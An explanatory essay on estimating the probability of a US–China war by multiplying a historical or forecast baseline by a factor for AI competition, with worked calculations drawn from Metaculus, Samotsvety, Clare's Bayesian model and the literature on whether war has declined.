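# Estimating the Risk of US–China War by Multiplying a Baseline by an AI Factor

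## What a war baseline and an AI multiplier are

One way to estimate how competition over artificial intelligence changes the danger of war between the United States and China is to work with two numbers. The baseline is the probability of war over a stated period before AI competition enters the calculation. The AI multiplier is the number that scales the baseline up or down to represent the effect of that competition. In symbols:

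P(war with AI competition) = m × P(war without it)

P stands for probability and m for the multiplier. If m is 1, AI competition does not change the probability of war. A value above 1 means it makes war more likely, and a value below 1 means it makes war less likely. Suppose the baseline for a US–China war before 2035 is 15%. A multiplier of 1.2 then gives 18%, and a multiplier of 0.8 gives 12%. The 15% is only an illustration, but it matches the pooled forecast from 575 people, as of November 2025, on *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus.

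Separating the baseline from the multiplier is useful because the two numbers rest on different evidence. Past wars and forecasters' judgements inform the baseline, while past arms races, expert surveys and simulations inform the multiplier. The separation also helps people find out what they disagree about. Two analysts who put the risk of war at 12% and 30% may agree entirely about AI and differ over Taiwan, or the reverse. Many writers argue that AI raises the risk of war, but very few estimate by how much, and no widely cited estimate gives both numbers for the United States and China.

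The closest published analogue concerns nuclear weapons. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) uses forecasts from expert workshops to estimate a 1.3% chance of a US–China nuclear exchange by 2030. The estimate rises to 3.4% if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and falls to 1.1% if it does not, so the risk is about 3.1 times as high with deployment (3.4 divided by 1.1). Multiplying the 1.3% by 3.1 would wrongly give 4%, because the 1.3% is an average over futures with and without deployment and already includes part of the effect. An AI multiplier must likewise be applied to the risk of war without the AI factor.

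Hu and colleagues wrote for policymakers, analysts and civil society groups looking for places to intervene. Others want an estimate to help them set priorities. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, ranks war between great powers among the most pressing problems, partly because of AI. Funders have the same interest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays from a research programme whose philanthropic backers include Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. For a funder, the multiplier, m, can matter more than the total risk. Ending the AI competition would remove half of the war risk if m is 2, but only a sixth if m is 1.2.

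### Which war the number describes

A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two of the most powerful states, usually with a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Proxy wars, arms races, sanctions and sabotage do not count. The threshold comes from Correlates of War, an academic project that compiles data on conflicts and defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (Levy, 1994) uses a similar definition, requiring an average of 1,000 battle deaths a year and at least one great power on each side.

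There is less agreement on which states are great powers. Levy's test combines military strength, the ability to project force beyond a country's borders, a large role in international politics, and recognition by other states. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that no standard list exists and uses the United States, China, Russia and India. Goldstein, in *Data Analysis 3*, reprints a list by Levy that runs to 1975, excludes India and includes China only from 1949. By that list, the United States and China have already fought one great-power war, in Korea from 1950 to 1953, in which the participating great powers suffered about 955,000 battle deaths.

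"US–China war", "great-power war" and "World War III" are three different events, though people often confuse them. A US–China war requires only those two countries. A great-power war can begin between any two great powers, such as China and India. World War III is defined by its scale. Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* requires more than 10 million deaths and belligerents that account for over 30% of the world's economy or over half of its population. Forecasters also answer questions about much smaller clashes. The page for Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) lists a question on 100 deaths in fighting between the United States and China.

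| Event | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China armed conflict with at least 100 deaths | before 2050 | 49% | Metaculus |
| US–China war | before 2035 | 15% | Metaculus |
| US–China war | before 2050 | 15% | Metaculus |
| War with the US, China, Russia or India on each side, at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year | before 2050 | about 30% | 80,000 Hours |
| "World War Three" | before 2050 | 22% | Metaculus |
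| US–China nuclear exchange | by 2030 | 1.3% | Hu and colleagues |

The threshold alone makes a large difference. For the same two countries and the same deadline, the probability is 49% for a clash that kills 100 people and 15% for a war. Using 49% as the baseline for war would make the estimate more than three times too high, even before applying the AI multiplier.

The table also shows why numbers from different sources do not combine well. Different groups of people gave the two 15% figures for a US–China war. Taken together, the figures would imply no risk between 2035 and 2050, which nobody believes. A world war on the scale in the table would almost certainly have great powers on both sides, so it should be a small part of the 30%. Yet 22% is nearly three-quarters of 30%, and the forecaster who gave the 30% figure thinks World War III is much less likely than 22%. An analyst who takes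 a baseline from one row but uses another row's definition will make a mistake without noticing.

*War between the US and China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented a forecast about great powers in general as if it were about the US and China. A commenter, who put the odds of a serious US–China war by 2050 at 10–20%, objected that the forecast also covered Russia, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

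Survey results can also be mistaken for probabilities. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40% of the strategists and foresight experts surveyed expected another world war within ten years. That figure is a share of people, and their average estimate of the probability of war could be quite different. If the 40% each thought a world war barely more likely than not, and the other 60% thought it nearly impossible, the average estimate would be far below 40%.

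### Annual rate and cumulative probability

The figures in the table cover different periods, and two more terms make it possible to compare them. The annual rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that war breaks out in a given year if it has not already done so. The cumulative probability is the chance of at least one war over the whole period.

80,000 Hours gives a simple example. Over the past 500 years about two great-power wars occurred per century, counting only the largest, which suggests an annual rate of 2%. Adding up 2% eighty times would give 160%, which is impossible. The correct method is to find the chance that all eighty years stay peaceful and subtract it from 1. Each year stays peaceful with probability 0.98, so:

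P(at least one war in 80 years) = 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.80

A rate that seems negligible in any one year thus adds up to about 80% over a long lifetime. The calculation assumes that the rate never changes and that the years are independent, so a tense year doesn't change the odds for the next one. Neither assumption is realistic, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Crises cluster, and a settlement between rivals can calm relations for a decade. The conversion still matters because an analyst must decide whether to apply m to the annual rate or to the cumulative probability, and the two give different answers.

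### Why AI might raise the risk, or lower it

The most common argument is that a government that expects its rival to be first to build AI that could do most human jobs has a reason to attack while it still can. Such AI might speed up a country's economic growth, giving it more resources for war. It might also yield new weapons, or a way to track and disable an opponent's nuclear arsenal. Bargaining does not easily remove the reason to attack, because any deal reflects the current balance of power, and the side that is about to become stronger cannot convincingly promise to honour it afterwards. 80,000 Hours considers this commitment problem central to US–China relations even without AI, because of China's economic growth.

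Another worry is that automated weapons and faster planning leave less time to explain an accident or call off a response. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks), when neither side can tell how far the other has got. RAND, a US research organisation, says in its summary of an article by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak that software advising leaders in a crisis might give them wrong or overly hawkish advice.

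Those four researchers examine six ways AI could lead to war and conclude that none is likely to start a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons still discourage attack, and human oversight and international institutions limit the damage from mistakes. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, develops the nuclear point. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against an opponent who can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks and find other means of delivery. In his view, even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Kreps thinks AGI could even improve prediction and reduce misunderstanding between states, which would push m below 1.

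Fearon's argument is strong on what the technology could achieve, but war depends on what leaders believe it could achieve, as Mueller stresses in his essay in the collection. If Beijing or Washington wrongly concluded that the other was months away from neutralising its nuclear deterrent, the multiplier would exceed 1 for as long as the error lasted. The same distinction applies to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, because an AI that never launches a weapon can still frighten the people who do.

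The claim that "AI probably won't cause a major war" is also compatible with an m above 1. With a baseline of 15%, a multiplier of 1.3 adds 4.5 percentage points. War would remain unlikely, and AI would account for less than a quarter of the risk, so a sceptic could accept this multiplier and still make the same argument. Much of the disagreement between people who are worried about AI causing war and people who are not may be about multipliers that neither side has stated.

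### Three questions to put to any estimate

The baseline may come from the record of past wars or from people's forecasts, which may already account for AI. On the Metaculus page for the question on World War III, users list "AGI/ASI coming soon" among the factors that raise its likelihood (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability). If forecasters have already raised their numbers because of AI, multiplying by an AI factor counts the same risk twice. The 15% figure for a US–China war may contain some of the same reasoning, so the assumption that it is a risk "without AI competition" needs to be justified.

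A plausible story about how AI could cause a war shows at most that the multiplier, m, is above 1, not whether it is closer to 1.05 or 3. The six pathways in the RAND summary come without numbers, which is typical. Anyone who proposes a figure should be able to cite evidence for it, such as the effect of an earlier arms race or a pair of forecasts with and without rapid AI progress, and say how much the figure would change if that evidence proved misleading.

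Multiplying the baseline by an AI factor makes sense where AI aggravates an existing danger, for instance by making a crisis over Taiwan harder to defuse. It works poorly where AI creates a route to war that the baseline doesn't cover, such as an attack on a rival's data centres to stop it from building a decisive AI system. The probability of that kind of war needs to be estimated separately and added to the scaled baseline. For example, two countries with almost no other quarrel would have a baseline close to zero, and tripling it would leave it close to zero even if one country were preparing to bomb the other's data centres.

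## Calculating a baseline from past wars

One advantage of using the historical record for the baseline is that almost all of it predates competition over AI, so there is little AI effect to remove. But the record does include earlier competitions over battleships, bombers and nuclear missiles, so the multiplier should represent only what AI adds beyond an ordinary arms race.

Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, set out a calculation that anyone can check line by line. Stephen Clare, who later wrote the 80,000 Hours guide to great-power conflict, wanted the probability of a war between any great powers before 2100. He started from about two such wars a century, or 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without one is:

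0.98⁷⁷ ≈ 0.21

Even at a constant rate of 2% a year, the long peace had a 21% chance of happening, so it does not show whether the risk has fallen. Clare therefore considered two hypotheses. Under "constant risk", the rate is still 2% a year. Under "durable peace", changes since the Second World War, such as nuclear weapons and trade, have cut the rate by 80%, to 0.4% a year, and 77 peaceful years would have had a probability of 0.996⁷⁷, or about 73%.

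He asked himself how far he would believe each hypothesis if he did not know how long the peace had lasted, and settled on 65% for constant risk and 35% for durable peace. He then updated these starting weights (his priors) with Bayes' rule, which favours whichever hypothesis made the actual outcome more likely:

Weight on constant risk = (0.65 × 0.21) ÷ (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 0.35

The peace thus reverses the weights, to 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace. Averaging the two hypotheses with the new weights gives the chance of at least one war in the next 77 years:

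P(war by 2100) = 0.35 × (1 − 0.98⁷⁷) + 0.65 × (1 − 0.996⁷⁷) ≈ 0.45

The same mixture can be applied to shorter periods. Over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, constant risk gives 43% and durable peace gives 11%, so the weighted average is about 22%.

Clare also tried other priors. Starting with an 80% probability on constant risk raises the figure for 2100 to 55%, and starting with 40% lowers it to 35%. He thought even this range was probably too narrow. He also acknowledged that his prior was hard to separate from the evidence he was updating on, the 77 years of peace. Scholars proposed nuclear deterrence and trade partly to explain why there had been no great-power war since 1945. Anyone whose prior reflects those explanations has already counted the peace to some extent, and updating on it counts it again.

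Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, put the probability of the same event at 23.5%, about half of Clare's figure. That is roughly 0.35% a year, below even his rate for durable peace, so his model would give a slightly higher estimate even with no weight on constant risk. The group discussed AI as a possible cause of war, so its 23.5% is not an AI-free baseline either.

### Has war declined?

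How much weight durable peace deserves depends partly on a longer dispute about whether war has declined. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of almost every kind, from homicide to war between states, has fallen over the centuries. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, points out that Pinker's evidence on war consists mostly of line graphs of standard data. Such graphs can mislead because most wars are small and a few are enormous, so several decades without an enormous one may be due to chance.

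The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the idea more formally in *Only the Dead* (2019). He counted how often two states used force against each other, and divided by the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight. Without the division, the count would tend to rise because the world has more states than it did in 1816. He then used a change-point algorithm to search for years when the rate shifted by more than chance would explain. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any other period since 1800 apart from the world wars. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he called a drop at the end of the Cold War "about the only good news".

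*Is War Disappearing?*, a chapter from an online textbook, repeats the exercise with newer data through 2014. It counts threats as well as uses of force. Outside the world wars, the rate keeps returning to a little under 0.75% per pair of states a year, and the decades just after the Napoleonic Wars are the calmest.

These results are less relevant to great powers than they seem. If the world has about 50 wars a century and two of them are between great powers, the great-power wars could stop altogether without visibly changing the average, as Clare notes. States with nuclear weapons may also clash as often as before but take more care to stop short of war. Braumoeller's rate would then stay level even as the danger of a great-power war fell.

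Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, studied large wars using the 95 wars between states that Correlates of War records from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated alternative histories that kept the dates of the wars but drew their sizes at random from the record. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the one since 1940. He estimated that the present pattern would have to last about another 100 years before statisticians could confidently tell it from luck.

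The observed rate of large wars halved, but the test would need another century of data to confirm a change of that size, so the lack of confirmation so far is only weak evidence against a real decline. Clauset acknowledges that the underlying risk may have changed after 1945, though not dramatically. His large wars also include many in which no two great powers fought each other, such as the Iran–Iraq War. He suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, leaving the world total about the same. If so, the risk of great-power war could have fallen sharply while the world total stayed constant.

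Other statisticians do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used an algorithm that divided the record wherever the pattern of battle deaths shifted, without any dates chosen in advance. A penalty for each extra division kept it from reacting to every fluctuation. The algorithm found changes around 1910 and 1950, and possible ones in the 1830s and in 1994. The first two dates bracket the world wars, so the result is equally consistent with a lasting decline after 1950 and with an exceptionally violent 40 years followed by a return to normal.

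The strongest statistical evidence of a decline comes from *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel. It uses Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths each. About 1.34 wars a year began up to 1950. At that rate, the next 61 years would have brought about 82 wars, but there were only 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. Among wars above the median size of about 4,200 deaths, the old rate would have produced about 40, but there were 28, and the probability of so few at the old rate is about 3%. For the largest wars, the evidence is ambiguous because there are so few of them.

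Whether war appears to have declined also depends on the measure. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards, but none when the analysis uses untransformed war sizes. Several of these studies divide battle deaths by world population, which makes a decline easier to find. This is a sensible way to measure a person's risk of dying in battle, but a baseline needs the chance that a war begins, which population growth doesn't obviously affect.

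The figures from Spagat and colleagues can also be used to check Clare's assumption that durable peace means an 80% cut. They show smaller falls, of 40% (49 wars instead of 82) and 30% (28 instead of 40). War between great powers may have declined more, since nuclear weapons restrain great powers in particular, but there are too few cases to measure this.

### What the war data leave out

Braumoeller and Clauset both relied on the Correlates of War dataset, whose coverage is weakest in the early period that they compare with the present. Its data begin in 1816, the year after Waterloo, with 23 states, all European except the United States and Turkey. For years before 1920, a country counts as a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and senior diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. Another dataset, with looser criteria, has about 135 states in 1816. One reader of Clare's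 post objected that Braumoeller was in effect comparing Europe at its calmest with the whole world in the late twentieth century.

Spagat and colleagues point out that the list of wars between states includes none in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. It also shows China at peace until 1884, even though China had fought Britain in the Opium Wars long before then. These omissions make the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was and so hide any later decline in war.

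Reiter and two co-authors made their own list with a threshold of 500 battle deaths, and found that Correlates of War had also missed wars after 1945, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s. They also found that the Soviet Union took part in the Korean War and China in the Vietnam War, so by their list American and Chinese forces have been on opposite sides of two wars since 1945, in Korea and Vietnam.

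For a great-power baseline, the 1816 start date of Correlates of War matters more than its missing colonial wars, because few of those wars had a great power on each side. The dataset leaves out more than two decades of earlier war between France and the other European powers. Clare's starting rate of 2% comes from separate lists that cover five centuries, so the problems with Correlates of War affect how much weight to put on each of his hypotheses but not the rate itself.

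### Choices that change the answer

Clare counts 77 years of peace from 1945, yet he also names the Korean War as the last war in which great powers fought each other. Under the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, there has been one great-power war since 1945. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, instead treat Korea as the closest call of the Cold War, because it never became a war between the two superpowers.

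The threshold also affects the rate before 1945. The figure of two wars a century includes only the largest great-power wars. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in six wars that each exceeded 1,000 battle deaths: the Crimean War, the Franco-Austrian War of 1859, the Austro-Prussian War of 1866, the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, and the two world wars. Six wars in 130 years is about 4.6% a year, more than double Clare's rate.

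The table shows what happens to his model when these inputs change. Apart from the changes listed, each row uses his own numbers.

| Change to the inputs | Weight on constant risk after updating | Any great-power war within 28 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 22% |
| Prior of 40% on constant risk | 16% | 16% |
| Prior of 80% on constant risk | 53% | 28% |
| Durable peace cuts the rate by 40%, not 80% | 50% | 36% |
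| Rate of 4.6% a year before 1945 | 9% | 27% |
| Korea counts as a war since 1945 | 73% | 34% |
| Rate of 4.6% a year, and Korea counts | 34% | 40% |

More than doubling the earlier rate, to 4.6% a year, adds only five percentage points to the estimate. At that rate, 77 years without war would have had a probability of about 3%, so the update puts almost all the weight on the hypothesis that peace is durable. Counting the Korean War makes a bigger difference because it removes much of the evidence that anything has changed. Starting the record in 1953 would lower the estimate to 23%, but choosing a start date just after a war makes the record look more peaceful.

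The last row applies the 1,000-death threshold consistently, and its 40% is nearly double Clare's answer. The figure could rise further depending on which countries count as great powers. China and India fought a war in 1962, for example, which counts only if India was already a great power. For a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, Clauset's model gives 43% over 100 years, while Clare puts the chance this century at about 10%. In Clauset's model, any war can grow to any size, whoever is fighting. Clare is surely right that the identity of the combatants matters a great deal, because a border war between Belize and Guatemala is less likely to become a world war than one between China and India.

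Nuclear weapons are the main reason to resist the higher figures. China did not test one until 1964, so neither the nineteenth-century wars nor Korea shows how the United States and China behave when each can destroy the other's cities. Clare cites the political scientist Greg Cashman, who writes that most researchers think nuclear weapons greatly reduce the chance of war between two states that have them. The chance is not zero, since India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999. According to Cashman, nuclear weapons also do little to prevent crises and smaller clashes.

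Kempkey and colleagues doubt that the Cold War shows deterrence to be safe. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. They think the superpowers avoided war by managing, sometimes barely, a risk that was always high. The alarms are consistent with that reading, but also with a more comforting one, because someone checked each warning and found it false. The near misses therefore do not settle whether 77 years of peace came from a low risk or from good luck, which is the question that separates the two hypotheses. They are still a reason to give the constant-risk hypothesis some weight, and to distrust an estimate that gives it almost none.

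### From any great-power war to a US–China war

All these figures are for a war between any great powers. To get a baseline for the United States and China, an analyst has to decide what share of the risk belongs to that pair. The share applies to the annual rate, which then has to be compounded again. If the pair carries half of the risk, Clare's 2% and 0.4% become 1% and 0.2%:

P(US–China war within 28 years) = 0.35 × (1 − 0.99²⁸) + 0.65 × (1 − 0.998²⁸) ≈ 0.12

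The result is slightly more than half of 22%, because a cumulative probability grows more slowly as it gets higher.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the US–China pair accounts for half the risk. The United States, China, Russia and India form six pairs. If each pair accounted for an equal share of the risk, the US–China figure would be about 4%. If the US–China pair accounted for three-quarters, it would be about 17%.

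An equal split is almost certainly wrong. Kempkey and colleagues cite research on long-running rivalries which found that roughly 5% of country pairs account for a disproportionate share of wars. The United States and China resemble these pairs in several ways. They have fought before, they disagree over Taiwan, and the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, whose vessels regularly confront Chinese ones in the South China Sea.

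There are also reasons not to go much above half. Russia is at war with Ukraine, which NATO members arm, and Chinese and Indian troops have killed one another on their shared border. Braumoeller's measure of which states could realistically fight gives extra weight to neighbours, so China–India and China–Russia both rank above US–China. Trade may also make a US–China war less likely. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that growth in US–China trade had reduced the chance of conflict between the two countries by 27%, though Clare suspects that such studies overstate the effect.

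One way to test a proposed share is to check how much risk it leaves for the other pairs. Assigning three-quarters to the United States and China implies that the other five pairs combined, including the United States and Russia, carry only a third as much risk. The shares can total somewhat more than 100%, because a large war could involve several pairs at once, but this overlap is too small to justify an extreme share.

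Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, took an approach that doesn't require a share. In *Destined for War* (2017), he examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Applying that rate to China as the rising power and the United States as the ruling one gives a 75% chance of war over the whole transition, which can take decades. If the transition takes 50 years, this corresponds to about 2.7% a year, or 54% over 28 years, more than four times the 12% above.

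Clare thinks that Allison greatly overestimates how often such transitions end in war. The count depends on which cases are included, and historians are more likely to notice a transition that led to war than one that ended peacefully. It also mixes very different periods. Both of Allison's cases from after the Second World War, the Soviet challenge to the United States and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe, ended peacefully. Two cases are too few to establish a new rate, but they come from the nuclear age, unlike most of the other 14. Clare wrote in 2022 that he would be somewhat surprised if his own estimate of the chance of a US–China war this century exceeded about one in three. His model gives 28% by 2100 if the US–China pair accounts for half of the risk and 37% if it accounts for three-quarters, so his expectation fits a share closer to half.

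A reader who took up Allison's argument in the discussion of Clare's post also made a broader and stronger objection. Both of Clare's hypotheses assume a single rate for the rest of the century, so neither accounts for current tensions over Taiwan or would change if relations improved. Clare agreed that the circumstances of particular pairs of countries should influence a forecast.

For a US–China war in the nine years from 2026 to 2034, Clare's model gives about 4% if the two countries account for half of the risk, and even the inputs in the last row of the table give only about 9%. The illustrative baseline of 15% implies about 1.8% a year for this pair alone, nearly the 2% a year that Clare started with for all the great powers together. Anyone who prefers 15% to 4% is claiming that this rivalry is now far more dangerous than the historical record suggests, and AI may already be one of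 their reasons.

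## Taking a baseline from forecasters, and removing the AI already in it

Forecasters can weigh things that a count of past wars leaves out, such as China's military build-up or a change of policy in Washington. But they can also weigh AI, so anyone who starts from a forecast has to work out how much of the AI effect it already contains.

The most direct forecast of a US–China war before 2035 comes from Metaculus. In December 2024, 433 forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 9% probability, with a range of 5% to 20%. By mid-November 2025, the forecast had risen to 15%, which we use here as the illustrative baseline. The deadline was 11 months closer by then, which on its own should have lowered the probability slightly. Spread evenly over the time remaining, the risk rose from about 0.9% to 1.8% a year.

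Samotsvety (2024) forecast a deadlier event, a war in the next ten years that kills more than a million people in a single year. Five of the group's forecasters gave 20%, 20%, 21.5%, 25% and 40%. The pooled figure is 25% in the detailed results and 23% in the summary table. Four of them also estimated the probability of a third world war, at 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%. Samotsvety pooled these with a geometric mean, which is less affected by a high outlier than an ordinary average, and got 15%. An ordinary average would be 18%.

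Prediction markets are another source. Polymarket users bet real money on contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a contract's price can serve as a rough probability. Polymarket Explorer's *US x China Military clash before 2027?* showed 5% in May 2026. Under that market's rules, warning shots don't count, but a deliberate ramming that makes a hole in a military ship does, and both countries' coast guards count as military. A ramming in the South China Sea could therefore count even if nobody died. Manifold runs similar markets with play money, and its *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* stood at 32% in the same month.

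| Event | Forecast made | Forecasters | Probability | Average annual rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | Dec 2024 | 433 | 9% | 0.9% | Metaculus |
| US–China war before 2035 | Nov 2025 | 575 | 15% | 1.8% | Metaculus |
| "Active warfare" between the US and China before 2027 | Nov 2025 | 294 | 2.5% | 2.2% | Metaculus |
| US–China military clash before 2027 | May 2026 | not shown | 5% | 8% | Polymarket Explorer |
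| Full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030 | May 2026 | 938 | 32% | 10% | Manifold |
| Any war killing over 1 million people in a year, within ten years | Oct 2024 | 5 | 25% | 2.8% | Samotsvety |
| "World War Three" before 2050 | Sept 2026 | 3,300 | 22% | 1.1% | Metaculus |

As annual rates, the two Metaculus figures from November 2025 are close, at 2.2% for the near term and 1.8% for the longer one. The rates for a clash and for an invasion of Taiwan are several times higher, but neither is a forecast of a US–China war. An invasion would lead to one only if the United States fought. If the 32% forecast for an invasion and the 15% forecast for a war are both right, an invasion has less than a 50% chance of leading to a US–China war, even if every such war would start with an invasion. Someone who is sure that the United States would defend Taiwan must therefore think that the 32% is too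 high or the 15% is too low.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Nobody knows how accurate forecasts like these are. The Metaculus question opened in 2021 and closes in 2035, so it will give one result after 13 years. Forecasters build their reputations mainly on questions that resolve within months. It would take roughly 150 to 200 independent results to tell whether events they put at 15% happen 15% of the time rather than 10%, which is more than questions about great-power wars will ever provide.

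A good record on imminent events may not carry over to distant ones either. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reported a spike in bets on war an hour before the US strikes on Iran began. If some of those traders had inside information, the market was a good guide to what would happen that day. Forecasts of a US–China war in 2033 can't draw on such information, because nobody in any government yet knows whether there will be one.

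Forecasts of the same event also disagree within a single website. In Metaculus' *US-China war before 2035?* (2024), a pair of conditional forecasts, 22 forecasters gave a 5% chance of war if the United States says it will use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and 4.9% if it does not. Together these imply an overall probability between 4.9% and 5%, but the main question stood at 15%. Some of the 22 may have answered when the pair opened in April 2024 and never returned, which would explain part of the gap. A similar pair about American sea-launched cruise missiles, also titled *US-China war before 2035?*, had 10% and 4%, from six people.

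Agreement between sources can also mislead, because forecasters read one another's forecasts. One Samotsvety member started from Metaculus' figure for a US–China war, then 10%, when estimating the chance of a third world war. Manifold's market on Taiwan resolves the same way as the matching Metaculus question. Individual forecasters can still disagree widely. Another Samotsvety member put the chance of a US–China war within ten years above 50% when the Metaculus crowd put it at about 10%.

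Experts on the region don't settle the matter. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts and scenarios from 2013 to 2023. Many experts thought China would probably use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, yet forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low. Both could be right, since force can fall well short of an invasion.

The instability of the baseline is a serious problem for estimating the AI effect. The Metaculus forecast rose from 9% in December 2024 to 15% in November 2025, a factor of about 1.7, which is more than many people would propose for AI. An analyst who applied a multiplier of 1.3 to the December 2024 figure would get about 12%, less than the November 2025 figure with no multiplier. It is safer to average several readings, or to carry a range such as 9% to 15% through the calculation.

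AI might explain some of the rise, but the Metaculus numbers can't show how much. The crowd gained 142 forecasters between the two readings, and the news in November 2025 included Chinese warnings over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### AI inside the forecasts

The risk of double counting is clearest with the 80,000 Hours guide. Its author put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, based partly on AI's potential to upset the balance of power. Multiplying that estimate by an AI factor would count the same argument twice.

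The evidence from Metaculus is less direct. Its World War III forecast appears beside a list of factors that includes the approach of AGI and ASI. The list gives the direction of each factor but not its size, and forecasters can predict without agreeing with any of it. The list makes some double counting likely in the 22%, but it doesn't show whether the AI effect is 2% or 50%.

One Samotsvety forecaster did provide numbers. This person put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at about 40%, the chance of a war with over a million deaths at about 60% if it arrives, and the chance of such a war at about 25% if it doesn't. Together these give:

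0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39%

That is close to 40%, the highest of the five figures in the group's forecast. Without superintelligence the figure would have been 25%, so superintelligence accounts for more than a third of this person's total. The forecaster said they were unsure about the inputs and that an AI takeover might be hard to classify as a war or as something else. The 25% may still include some effect of AI, since governments can compete over the technology even if no one reaches superintelligence.

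Other members of the group seem to have left AI out of their reasoning. The person who gave 21.5% took it from death rates in wars between 1400 and 2000. Another assigned 20 percentage points to China and Taiwan and 5 to everything else. The pooled 25% therefore blends forecasts that include a large AI effect with forecasts that include little or none. If only the 40% forecast included an AI effect, replacing it with 25% would lower the pooled figure to about 22%. Metaculus presumably blends forecasts in the same way, from hundreds of people who don't publish their reasoning.

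Adding Samotsvety's figures for war and AI would also double-count wars caused by AI. The group gave a separate 10% probability to AI killing over a million people in a year, and it counted an event under every heading that fit, so a war caused by AI would fall under both "war" and "AI".

### The correction

To remove an AI effect from a forecast, it helps to convert the probability P into a cumulative hazard, H:

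H = −ln(1 − P)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The cumulative hazard is roughly the annual rates added up over the whole period. Unlike a probability it has no upper limit, so an analyst can multiply or divide it without getting an impossible result. Let k be the AI effect that the forecast already includes. Dividing H by k and converting back gives the baseline:

P without AI = 1 − e^(−H ÷ k)

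For a 15% forecast, H is about 0.163. If the forecast already includes an AI factor of 1.5, dividing H by 1.5 gives 0.108, which corresponds to a baseline without AI of about 10%. Someone who overlooked this and multiplied by 1.5 again would get an H of 0.244, or about 22%. That would apply a total factor of 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5) to the baseline H, which is larger than anyone involved believes.

| AI effect already in a 15% forecast (k) | Baseline without AI | Result of multiplying by the same factor again |
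|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 15% | 15% |
| 1.1 | 14% | 16% |
| 1.25 | 12% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 22% |
| 2 | 8% | 28% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% |

An analyst whose multiplier equals k can skip the correction when estimating the total risk, because dividing by 1.5 and then multiplying by 1.5 returns the original 15%. The total changes only if the analyst disagrees with the forecasters about AI. An analyst who uses a multiplier of 1.5 but thinks the forecasters allowed for only 1.2 should multiply H by 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25, which gives about 18%. A funder or government that wants to know how much risk would remain if the competition ended still needs the baseline without AI.

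As with the nuclear forecasts by Hu and colleagues, an average over futures with and without a development contains only part of its effect. For the Samotsvety forecaster, k is about 1.7 (the H for 39% divided by the H for 25%), while the factor for a world with superintelligence is about 3.2 (the H for 60% divided by the H for 25%). Applying 3.2 to the 25% gives the forecaster's 60%, but applying it to the 39% gives 79%, which is far too high.

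### Asking forecasters for the missing number

The best way to learn k is to ask the forecasters. An event page from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a suitable format. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate geopolitical predictions) first estimated the chance of a nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths by 2045, then judged how particular events would affect that chance. A survey on US–China war could use the same two steps, with AI competition as one of the events.

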